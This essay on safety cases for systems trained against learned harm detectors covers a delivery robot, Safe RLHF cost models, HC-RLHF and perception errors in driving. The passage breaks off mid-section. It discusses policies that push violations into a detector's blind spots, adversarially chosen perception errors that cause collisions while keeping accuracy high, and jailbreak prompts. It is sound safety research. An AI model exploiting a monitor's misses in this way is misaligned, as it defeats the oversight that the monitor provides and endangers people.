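# Arguing that a safety constraint holds when a learned detector reports the violations

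## The constraint, the detector and the argument that joins them

A safety constraint is a limit on how often, or how badly, a system may cause a stated harm while it pursues its goal. Engineers can sometimes write the harm as a formula over quantities the machine measures directly, such as the torque on a joint, but often they cannot. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the example of driving manoeuvres that people find risky or uncomfortable but are hard to quantify.

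In such cases engineers may use a detector, a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless cases to classify new ones. Like all trained models, detectors make mistakes. When engineers optimize the system against the detector's output, behaviour that causes harm the detector misses scores as well as behaviour that causes no harm. A safety argument for such a system has to account for the detector's errors and for how optimization affects them.

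### A robot that must keep its distance

An example is a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements. Its operator wants short delivery times and sets one rule, that the robot must not pass within a metre of a person. A trained detector receives images from a camera and reports a violation whenever it classifies someone as closer than that.

The rule and the detector are invented, but delivery robots already share streets with people, and their perception sometimes fails. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 a robot in Tallinn entered a crosswalk against a red light and a bus driver braked, injuring up to nine passengers. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the operator, Starship Technologies, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for disorienting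 the sensors. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms that involve AI, describes a Serve Robotics robot whose three sensor systems all failed to detect the glass wall of a bus shelter. These are ordinary failures of perception, and nothing in these accounts suggests that training had pushed the robots towards them. A safety argument has to deal with such failures before it addresses optimization.

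In the running example, true harm means that the robot came within a metre of someone during a trip, whatever the camera recorded. H is 1 for a trip with such a close pass and 0 for a trip without one. D is 1 if the detector reports a violation on that trip and 0 if it does not. To keep the counting simple, we assume that a trip contains at most one close pass and that any report on a trip with a close pass refers to that pass. A miss is then a trip with H = 1 and D = 0, and a false alarm is a trip with H = 0 and D = 1.

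These plain words are worth keeping because different fields use opposite technical terms for the error that matters for safety. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete published safety case for a camera-based pedestrian detector in a simulated car, counts an overlooked pedestrian as a false negative. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents FOCAL, a control method in which a trained "hazard critic" screens actions, and counts an unsafe action that the critic passes as feasible as a false positive.

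False alarms also matter, because they slow deliveries and can be dangerous. The SMIRK developers judged that unnecessary emergency braking can kill and that the driver has no chance to counteract it. They rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but in that case the driver could still brake.

A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. The reference policy is the behaviour under which engineers tested the detector, perhaps that of an early, cautious version of the robot or of a human operator steering it by remote control. The optimized policy is the behaviour that results from training the robot for fast deliveries subject to the detector. The distinction matters because an error rate depends on the policy as well as on the detector. The FOCAL evaluation, for example, labels each step by the worst cost in the rest of the episode, so the measured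 errors reflect both the critic and what the policy did next.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on reports

The operator's wish, written as an optimization problem, is to choose a policy π that solves

maximize Eπ[R] subject to Eπ[H] ≤ α.

Here R is the reward for a trip (higher for a faster delivery), Eπ means the average over trips under policy π, and α is the highest rate of harm that the operator accepts, say 1 trip in 1,000. Since H is 0 or 1, its average is the share of trips with a violation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the general form, the constrained Markov decision process, to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. That form adds up costs over all the steps of a run and allows several limits at once.

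A limit on an average allows violations to be concentrated in one place. The robot could violate the rule on every trip past one school, keep its distance everywhere else, and still meet the limit if only 1 trip in 1,000 goes that way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected cost over random starting states and disturbances, under dynamics that the learner does not know, so the learner can only estimate whether a policy is within its limit. A stricter alternative forbids any violation at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such constraints as hard to learn, and note that engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism outside the learned policy.

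The robot has no direct access to H during a trip, so engineers put the detector in its place:

maximize Eπ[R] subject to Eπ[D] ≤ α.

Constraining a learned cost and constraining the true cost look like similar problems, but they can have different solutions. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots against a standard learned cost. On one navigation task, the policies met the learned constraint, but their true cost averaged 26.97 against a limit of 20. Policies trained on the true cost averaged 20.70.

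Simple bookkeeping shows where the gap can open. Every violation is either reported or missed, and every report is either a true one or a false alarm. Therefore

share of trips with harm = share with a report − share with a false alarm + share with a miss.

False alarms can only raise the reported rate above the true rate, so ignoring them still gives a valid upper bound. The share of trips with harm is at most α plus the share of trips with a miss, where misses are counted under the optimized policy because that is the policy that will be deployed.

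### One trip in ten thousand

Suppose that 1% of trips under the reference policy contain a violation, and that the detector misses 1% of those. Then the fraction of all trips with an unreported violation is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. In a million trips, 10,000 would contain a violation, and the detector would report 9,900 of them and miss 100.

The 1% miss rate is the share of violations that the detector fails to report, not its overall error rate. A detector that never reported anything would be right about 99% of these trips, because 99% contain no violation, but it would miss every violation. For this reason, the SMIRK developers set a limit on misses (at most 7% within 50 metres) as well as a requirement for accuracy.

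The unit of the miss rate also matters, because published rates often refer to single camera images, whereas the running example counts trips. If a close pass lasts half a second and the camera takes ten images a second, the detector has five chances to detect the pedestrian. With a 7% miss rate per image and independent errors, it would fail on all five in fewer than two passes per million. But the errors are not independent, because glare or a dark coat that hides a pedestrian in one image usually does so in the next. SMIRK's requirements therefore include a rule for sequences: in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

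Both factors in the product describe the reference policy, and training can change either. A log with no reports is equally consistent with a robot that has learned to keep its distance and with one whose remaining violations all happen where the detector misses them.

### Penalty, filter and gate

What a miss does depends on the job that engineers give the detector.

When the detector is used as a penalty, it works during training. The usual method, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out in detail, sets a penalty λ for each reported violation and trains the policy to maximize R − λD. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the rate of reports is above the limit and lowers it if the rate is below. If the robot draws reports on 3 trips in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, λ rises until shortcuts that bring the robot close to people no longer increase R − λD. But a missed violation incurs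 no penalty, whatever the value of λ, so raising λ does not directly discourage it.

Penalties change behaviour. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, describes results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning without constraints earned high rewards but exceeded the safety limits. Methods with an adjustable penalty kept to the limits more consistently than a well-known method that restricts the size of each policy change, but according to the survey, neither approach guarantees safety on an individual run.

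As a filter, the detector runs while the robot is out on a delivery. The robot proposes a movement, the detector judges whether it would bring the robot within a metre of someone, and the control software blocks it if so. This is harder than reporting because the detector has to predict a close pass. FOCAL uses its critic this way, and states in its evaluation that keeping to the constraint depends on the critic classifying the proposed actions correctly. A filter can also select for the detector's misses without any further training. If the software considers many candidate movements and takes the fastest one that passes, it may choose one that the detector should have rejected.

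When the detector is used as a gate, its reports determine whether a new version of the robot goes into service. The developer might drive the new version for 10,000 trips and release it only if the detector reports violations on 10 or fewer. Even if the detector was not used in training, a developer who discards versions until one passes is slowly optimizing against the gate by hand.

An engineer could save effort by using one detector for all these jobs, but a gate built from the same model as the penalty will miss the same violations. If training has steered a robot into those violations, the robot will pass the gate too, and that pass will add little to the evidence in the training log.

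### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes it as a document that engineers start during development and maintain until the system goes out of service. It consists of claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it comes within a metre of a person on no more than 1 trip in 1,000 in a named city, at pavement speed, in daylight.

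Feakins and colleagues criticize much recent work on safety cases for the most capable AI models because it concentrates on the decision to deploy, where the argument is that the developer tested the finished system and found nothing wrong. They observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. A robot whose only evidence of safety is the gate has the weakness they describe. But nobody designs a trained policy part by part as they would an engine, so the argument for its safety has to rely more on testing.

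A good case is also written to be challenged. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Some defeaters rebut the claim, as footage of an unreported close pass would. Others undercut the support for it. If all the test trips turned out to have been on dry days, the claim might still be true, but the evidence would cover much less than it seemed to.

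### Why the inner steps should be deductive

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, proposes that every interior step of such an argument, where claims rest on other claims, should be deductive. A step is deductive if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the truth of the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. Rushby would confine induction to the leaves, where test results and other observations support the lowest claims. People weigh that evidence and accept a claim once the support passes some threshold. The deductive steps then use the accepted claims as premises.

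One of his reasons is practical. Safety cases are too long for any reviewer to hold a whole one in mind. Reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, but an inductive step contains an admitted gap, and if the authors rely on another part of the case to fill it, the reviewer has to find that part.

The other reason is that an inductive step leaves an assumption unstated. Suppose someone argues that the robot violates the rule on about 1 trip in 1,000, because the detector missed only 1% of violations in tests and reports a violation on no more than 1 trip in 1,000 in service. This step is inductive, and Rushby points out that such a step would become deductive if someone added the missing assumption. Here the assumption is that the violations the detector misses are no more frequent in service than they were in the tests. While it stays unwritten, nobody can estimate how much doubt the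 step contains, because anyone who knew what was missing ought to have added it. Once it is written down, a reviewer can ask for evidence that it holds.

Rushby anticipates the objection that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to construct. He replies that assurance is hard, and that induction only makes an argument appear simpler. He also suspects that the approach suits claims about software correctness better than claims about the safety of a whole system, a reservation that matters for a robot among pedestrians. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) nevertheless follow his rule in *The missing link*, which covers perception in automated driving and uses bounds on probabilities as its claims.

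Deduction moves doubt into the evidence without reducing the total, so the evidence needs close inspection. Rushby gives an example with invented probabilities, in which tests pass a correct system 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, partly because the procedure for judging test results is poor. If the engineers test only after the specification has scored well for testability, an incorrect system passes 13.33% of the time. A detector that serves as a gate has the same role as that judging procedure, so its quality limits how much a passed test can support the argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) later assess confidence by considering logical soundness, probability, the case's response to challenge, and the risks that remain.

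### Five premises

With the missing assumption written in, the argument for the delivery robot rests on five premises.

1. The detector's labels match the harm, so that a trip carries the label "violation" exactly when the robot came within a metre of a person.
2. The testers measured the miss rate soundly, on enough real violations and with none of the examples that had trained the detector.
3. The tests cover the conditions that matter for the claim, such as darkness, rain, crowds and people in wheelchairs.
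4. The agent does not make missed violations more frequent than they were under the reference policy.
5. A detection leads to a safe response.

Together, the labels, the measurement and the coverage support the claim that the reference policy has a missed violation on at most 1 trip in 10,000. The same bound holds for the optimized policy if the agent does not make missed violations more frequent. The constraint keeps reported violations to 1 trip in 1,000, so the total, reported and missed, is at most 11 trips in 10,000. An operator who needs the true rate to stay within 1 in 1,000 therefore has to hold reports to 9 in 10,000. Using the detector as a filter can lower the true rate, because a safe response to a report prevents the violation, and only the misses remain.

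This calculation requires the number of missed violations per trip to stay constant, and that number depends on how often violations occur as well as on the detector's miss rate. If training cut violations from 1% of trips to 0.1% while the detector's miss rate rose from 1% to 10%, there would still be a missed violation on 1 trip in 10,000.

The response to a detection needs its own argument. Bloomfield and colleagues require a safety monitor to have a guard that detects when the system is leaving its permitted region and a recovery action that brings it back in time. They warn that the recovery action will trigger too often if its threshold is too low. For the robot, stopping abruptly is a reasonable response on a wide pavement but a bad one in the middle of a crossing.

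They also advise keeping machine learning out of the guard, since the guard needs more assurance than the component it monitors and learning may make its behaviour impossible to verify. The operator could follow that advice by using a simple distance sensor to stop the robot for anything within a metre. But the robot would then stop for every lamppost, and on a narrow pavement it might never reach its destination. The operator chose a trained detector because the rule concerns people, and telling a person from a lamppost requires learning.

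Engineers can examine the labels, the measurement and the coverage before they train the robot against the detector, but not the premise about the agent, because it concerns behaviour that does not exist until training ends.

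## What the detector measures and what the constraint forbids

The safety argument assumes that the detector's labels match the harm. A detector can miss harm because its verdict is wrong or because a label is wrong, and these errors need different fixes.

The detector's verdict is wrong when it differs from the label the detector was trained to predict. Suppose the delivery robot passes 70 centimetres from a woman in a dark coat standing against a dark hedge. The detector reports no violation, but anyone who labelled the footage would mark one.

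When a label is wrong, the detector learns a wrong standard. Suppose the annotators worked from front-camera footage. The robot backs out of a blocked gateway and stops with a child 40 centimetres behind it. The footage shows only the gateway, so the annotators mark the trip as harmless. A detector that passes this trip matches its label, even though the robot broke the rule.

Let L be 1 for a trip that careful annotators would label as a violation and 0 otherwise. With H for true harm and D for a report, as before, missed harm splits into two parts:

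share of trips with missed harm = share with H = 1, L = 1, D = 0 + share with H = 1, L = 0, D = 0.

Closer agreement with the labels can shrink the part with L = 1 to zero, because that part consists of wrong verdicts, but it can't reduce the part with L = 0, which comes from wrong labels. Suppose a million trips contain 10,000 violations, and the annotators miss 300 of them because they happen behind the robot. A detector that agreed perfectly with the annotators would miss the same 300. Its measured miss rate would be zero, yet 3 trips in 10,000 would contain missed harm, three times what the argument allows. To find those trips, the operator needs evidence from outside the labelling process, such as a rear camera or an observer who follows the robot.

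Further training also may not fix some wrong verdicts, because the detector's input lacks the relevant fact. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, points out that two histories can look equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to know to act safely.

### How Safe RLHF builds its constraint

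The best-documented cases come from language models, where harm is a matter of judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fine-tune these models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model so that its answers receive a higher predicted reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a constraint on harm to this procedure. The language model is the policy, an answer is an action, and a trained "cost model" is the detector.

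Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Ranking these separately matters for a question such as how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. It also raised agreement between crowdworkers from 61.65% for a single overall preference to 66.53% for safety, though they still often disagreed about what the label should be.

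Each label also covers only one question and one answer, a limit that Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A fraudster could ask for a polite letter written as if from a bank, and later in the same conversation for a form that collects account details. Annotators who saw each exchange alone might reasonably mark both as safe. Those labels would be wrong, and a cost model that reproduced them perfectly would fail to detect the fraud.

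The cost model C gives each answer y to a question x a number, which should be positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. For a pair in which the crowdworkers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₀, training minimizes

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₀)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₀C(x, y₀)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The ranking term, on the left, is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other terms are small when each score has the same sign as its s. These sign terms alone set zero as the border between harmless and harmful, because the ranking term depends only on the difference between the two scores.

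On balanced test data from all rounds of training, a cost model of this kind matched the crowdworkers' safety labels 85.83% of the time, so it disagreed with them on about one verdict in seven. In one of the examples of wrong verdicts in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for a realistic lock-picking scene for a book and was told that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless reply as unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to words like "lock picking".

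They also had experts check the classifications that Safe RLHF's cost model gave to 1,000 answers. The model passed only 94, and the experts judged 8 of those harmful. Their own classifier passed 786 of the same answers, and the experts confirmed 714 of those as harmless, so the cost model must have flagged at least 628 harmless answers. But on a different set of questions, researchers who used a published version of the cost model found that it passed about 90% of Safe RLHF's answers. The pass rate evidently depends heavily on the questions or on how the evaluators set up the model.

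Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking term. With k answers to a question there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels and can push a harmless answer above zero. The loss above weakens this argument because each compared pair adds two sign terms, so the labels gain weight as fast as the comparisons do. The errors they found are real regardless of their cause. They propose instead to train a classifier directly on safe and unsafe labels, under a rule that counts any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This may well reduce wrong verdicts, but the rule introduces wrong labels of its own, and even a classifier that followed it perfectly would flag a lesson for an apprentice locksmith.

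### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every question and every answer that the model might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a constraint on the average,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d is a setting that makes the limit stricter or looser.

The change matters more here than it did for the robot because positive and negative scores can cancel. The robot's constraint limited an average of zeros and ones, so no reported trip could cancel another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this cancelling "safety compensation". If one answer scores −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, even though the cost model classifies the second answer as harmful.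 In one experiment, they started from a language model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer.

Their alternative penalizes the average of max(C, 0), so harmless answers contribute zero and cannot offset harmful ones. The penalty is zero only when no answer has a positive score. In models trained from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, this raised the share of answers that the cost model passed from 90.58% under Safe RLHF to 96.08%. GPT-4, which judged answers to a largely different set of questions, rated 51.16% of Safe RLHF's answers safe and 72.03% of theirs. GPT-4's lower figures may reflect harder questions, errors in the cost model, or both.

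Pandit and colleagues also use a maximum, but they take it after averaging, so their constraint still concerns the average. They chose this because they expected a constraint on every answer to make training brittle. They prove that the best policy under a fixed penalty weight λ exceeds the limit on the average score by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. In practice, they set λ by experiment, without calculating that largest reward. So "certifiable" in their title refers to an average of learned scores at an ideal optimum.

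To enforce the average constraint, Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty λ that the robot's training also used. The method solves

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ(E[C] + d),

where R is the predicted helpfulness. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none of them balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

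When the robot's detector missed a violation, the robot escaped a penalty. In Safe RLHF, a miss is rewarded, because the cost score can be negative. Training maximizes R − λC, so a harmful answer that the cost model scores at −10 adds 10λ to the objective. It also lowers the average cost, which loosens the constraint on every other answer. A confident miss is therefore worse than a marginal one, but accuracy doesn't distinguish them because it counts only the sign of each score.

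### HC-RLHF and the Seldonian test

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets even the constraint on the average score. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add such a guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, is a "Seldonian" algorithm, which must keep the probability of returning an unsafe solution below a level δ that the user chooses. It may return "No Solution Found" instead of a solution.

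HC-RLHF divides its questions into a training set and a safety set. On the training set it fits a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its spread must stay below a limit τ. It then has the candidate answer the m questions in the safety set, scores the answers with the cost model, and computes an upper confidence bound,

U = average score + t · (standard deviation / √m),

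where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. With the limit at zero, the method returns the candidate only if U ≤ 0. Suppose that 4,000 answers have an average score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. For δ = 0.1, t is about 1.28, so U is about −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 and the candidate passes. Had the average been −0.05, U would have been positive and the method would have returned nothing.

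Under the theorem, the result satisfies E[C] ≤ τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the scores are independent samples from one distribution and that their average is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of answers. For bounded scores, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the safety set contains. Chittepu and colleagues note that this last assumption fails if users rephrase their requests to evade detection.

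The theorem does not connect C to harm. The held-out questions protect against a candidate that did well on its training questions by luck, but they cannot reveal a harmful answer that scores low, because the test uses the same cost model as the training. HC-RLHF also leaves out Safe RLHF's sign terms and trains its cost model on rankings alone. Adding 100 to every score would leave that ranking loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no fixed relation to the border between harmless and harmful. A guarantee that the average score is below zero therefore needs a further check on what zero means.

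The experiments also use the learned score to measure failure. In 30 trials with a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that failed the constraint on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, 30 without a failure are just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Another experiment tested five values of the limit τ, from 0 down to −12, with one run at each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. Some evidence from outside the cost model comes from GPT-4, which judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 new questions and less harmless on 29. This comparison doesn't measure how often either method produces harmful answers.

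### Measuring the classifier's errors and allowing for them

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to filter actions and accounts for the classifier's measured error rates when choosing one. The system estimates the probability that each candidate action is harmful given the classifier's verdict, then picks the best action whose probability of harm is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes a default action that the designers assume to be safe, such as braking.

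To find that probability, the system runs the classifier on "internal test data", examples with known safety labels, and counts its errors. Bayes' rule then combines the error rates with a prior, the share of actions that are harmful before the classifier gives a verdict. Suppose that 1% of candidate actions are harmful, and that the classifier passes 1% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones. The probability that a passed action is harmful is then

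(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.000106,

or slightly more than 1 in 10,000.

The same test data also train the classifier, so the error rates would normally be too low. "Conservative testing" corrects for this by drawing a small region around the classifier's output for each test example. A harmful example counts as a possible miss if any point in its region would give the verdict "safe", and a harmless example counts as a pass only if every point would. Suppose this raises the miss rate in the calculation above to 2% and lowers the pass rate for harmless actions to 90%. The probability of harm then rises to about 2.2 in 10,000, and a system with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 must reject the action.

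The theorem states that any action allowed under these inflated estimates also satisfies the true limit on the probability of harm. Its assumptions carry a lot of weight:

- The classifier must respond smoothly, so that similar inputs give similar outputs.
- The test data must cover the situations the system will meet, densely enough for the regions around the examples to stand for the gaps between them.
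- The user must supply a correct prior.

Both the coverage and the prior depend on what the agent does. If training raised the share of harmful candidates from 1% to 10%, the first calculation would give about 12 in 10,000, even if the classifier stayed the same.

More data make the regions smaller and the estimates less cautious. Kim and colleagues prove a scaling law in which the system needs at most A·α⁻²ⁿ test examples to keep the rates of misses and false alarms below α, where n is the number of dimensions in the measurement and A is a constant. For n = 10, halving α multiplies this bound by 4¹⁰, about a million. The system may need far fewer examples than the bound, but the theorem alone gives little assurance that a practical number would be enough for camera images, which have many thousands of dimensions.

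In a simulated navigation task, an agent had to reach goals while avoiding hazardous regions. The internal test data held 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe examples. At its strictest settings, the system had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for a standard penalty method with equal reward. The simulator registers every collision, so both the labels and the final count are based on actual collisions in the simulation. The labels can still miss harm, because an action counted as unsafe only if a collision followed within 60 steps. An action that made a collision unavoidable 70 steps later would be labeled "safe".

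In the language experiment, the system chose among 16 candidate answers, and Safe RLHF's cost model supplied the safety labels in the test data. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce the cost model's errors. The same mathematics that bounds collisions in the simulator therefore bounds a learned score in the language task.

### Asking people directly

If the learned model is the weak point, one response is to remove it. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) does without learned reward and cost models because they can be misspecified and can fail when the policy starts producing unfamiliar answers. Instead, people judge which of two conversations is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single conversation is harmful at all. The method uses these judgments to adjust the policy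 and the penalty directly.

This requires an assumption about how judgments relate to harm. Liu and colleagues assume that each conversation has a hidden degree of harmlessness, and that a known, increasing function of it gives the probability that a person will call the conversation harmless. At the threshold, that probability is one half. If the function is the logistic function σ and 73% of people call a conversation harmless, it lies about one unit on the safe side. The calculation fails when people share a mistake. If most evaluators find dangerous medical advice reassuring, asking more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how harmless the advice seems. Removing the cost model eliminates its errors but doesn't correct wrong labels.

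The guarantee of Liu and colleagues covers where training ends up, and policies along the way may break the constraint. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that runs during training to satisfy it, including the slightly altered policies that the method tries out to find a direction for improvement. They maximize

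helpfulness + η · log(margin),

where the margin is the average harmlessness minus the required minimum, and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy back from the boundary. The method replaces the margin with a cautious estimate from human judgments and limits each step so that the margin can shrink by at most half.

By their theorem, all these policies keep a positive margin with high probability if four assumptions hold: the link between judgments and harmlessness is known, the starting policy is already safe, the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and near any boundary, some direction improves every constraint at risk. The margin is an average, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still give harmful answers.

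The method needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within roughly ε of the best achievable helpfulness, where d is the number of trainable parameters. Halving ε multiplies the ε⁻⁸ term by 256.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only an adapter with 8 parameters. Every policy in the three runs kept a positive estimated margin, whereas 43.5% of the policies under a version of Liu and colleagues' method did not. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the less cautious method. Each of the 300 training steps used 1,024 answers to estimate the margin and 512 pairs to estimate the improvement direction, with 256 evaluators per question, for a total of about 157 million judgments per run. People would need more than 200 years of full-time work to make that many judgments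 at ten seconds each.

The experiment had no human participants and simulated the evaluators using scores from Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. It shows that the algorithm satisfies a constraint when judgments follow the assumed link, but it doesn't test whether human judgments follow that link.

### When a bound on the score is enough

A guarantee about a detector's score is still useful if someone has shown that the score matches harm on the optimized policy's own outputs. A match on older data is weaker evidence, because training may have moved the policy towards answers that the older data did not contain.

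After three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label the final model's answers to a set of evaluation questions. The crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of the answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. If training had mainly taught the model to produce harmful answers that the cost model classified as safe, the crowdworkers would have seen those answers. Each round also made this outcome less likely by collecting new labels on answers from the model in training and fitting a new cost model to them. The result is good evidence that a cost model that misclassifies many answers can still be used to train a model to give fewer harmful ones.

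The result depends on which questions the model is asked. Pandit and colleagues gave Safe RLHF's model 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and their classifier scored 98 of the answers as unsafe. The crowdworkers also checked answers one at a time, as was done for the training labels, so they could not have detected the fraud spread over several exchanges.

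A developer could combine this check with the Seldonian test by using human labels in place of the cost model's scores. Suppose people label 4,000 of the final model's answers to new questions and find 98 harmful, again 2.45%. The same formula, with 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, gives an upper bound of about 2.8% at 90% confidence. That takes 4,000 judgments instead of 157 million, because people assess only the finished policy instead of guiding every step of training. The bound applies only to that policy and that mix of questions, so the developer would need a fresh sample after any further training.

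## From missed detections to accidents: the linking argument in automated driving

A harmful answer from a language model is itself the harm the constraint forbids, so people can count the harm by reading answers. In driving, a missed detection is only a possible cause of harm. A car that overlooks a vehicle in one frame usually detects it in the next, a tenth of a second later, and drives on normally. A car that overlooks a stopped vehicle for several seconds may hit it. An engineer therefore can't tell how often the car will crash just from how often its detector misses vehicles.

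In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) argued that engineers should derive perception requirements from the risk of a crash, and that test-set accuracy is only one of the quantities they need. Three years later, Salay and colleagues presented ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), a template for arguing from a detector's error rate to a car's crash rate.

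### Accurate perception can still cause crashes

Common accuracy measures don't account for where an error happens. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall, the share of real objects detected, as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. For the errors of three perception systems, they calculated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve, or how much speed it would lose unnecessarily. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. The harmless share is probably higher, because their test for possible collisions didn't account for lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical for braking were outside the vehicle's path.

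Engineers can also use this difference in training. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that driving models had a lower collision rate after training that prioritized the errors with the worst consequences.

A perception system can also score well while making an error that leads to a collision. *EPSM* (2025) describes a car that approaches an intersection, fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left, and is hit by it. Over the 28 frames before the collision, the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. A score that accounted for the distance to the missed vehicle fell from 0.74 to 0.04.

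In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested two planners, the software that decides how a car moves, in five simulated traffic situations. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each situation caused no collision. They then searched for errors that would cause a collision while keeping a standard accuracy score as high as possible. The search succeeded in all five situations, and most of the results scored above the 99th percentile of what a leading detector achieved on real recordings. In a left turn, one missed detection among nearly 400, combined with small errors in position and orientation, was enough to cause a collision. Random changes to these errors soon made the collision disappear, so chance would rarely produce such a combination.

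Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* that a detection with a higher score is not necessarily safer. Detectors draw a box around each object, and the standard score divides the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share by the total area they cover. If the labelled box for a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, a predicted box of 9 by 20 pixels inside it scores 0.9 but leaves part of the pedestrian in what the car treats as free road. A predicted box of 20 by 30 pixels around the whole pedestrian scores only 0.33, but a planner that keeps the car out of this box cannot hit the pedestrian.

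Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the labelled one. They enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors that the training images required, but this does not help if the detector predicts no box for a pedestrian. They also checked their safety argument with a theorem prover, and the proof failed at first. The argument assumed that the training data represented real operation perfectly and that the enlarged boxes covered every label, but it did not state that the labels covered the pedestrians, so it did not follow that the boxes did. The delivery robot's argument also needs this premise about labels. A method that only combined the confidence in the two stated premises could have given 100% confidence in a conclusion that did not follow from them.

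### How ISCaP divides the risk

ISCaP puts an upper bound on the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by misperception. A state is a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, one for each frame the detector processes.

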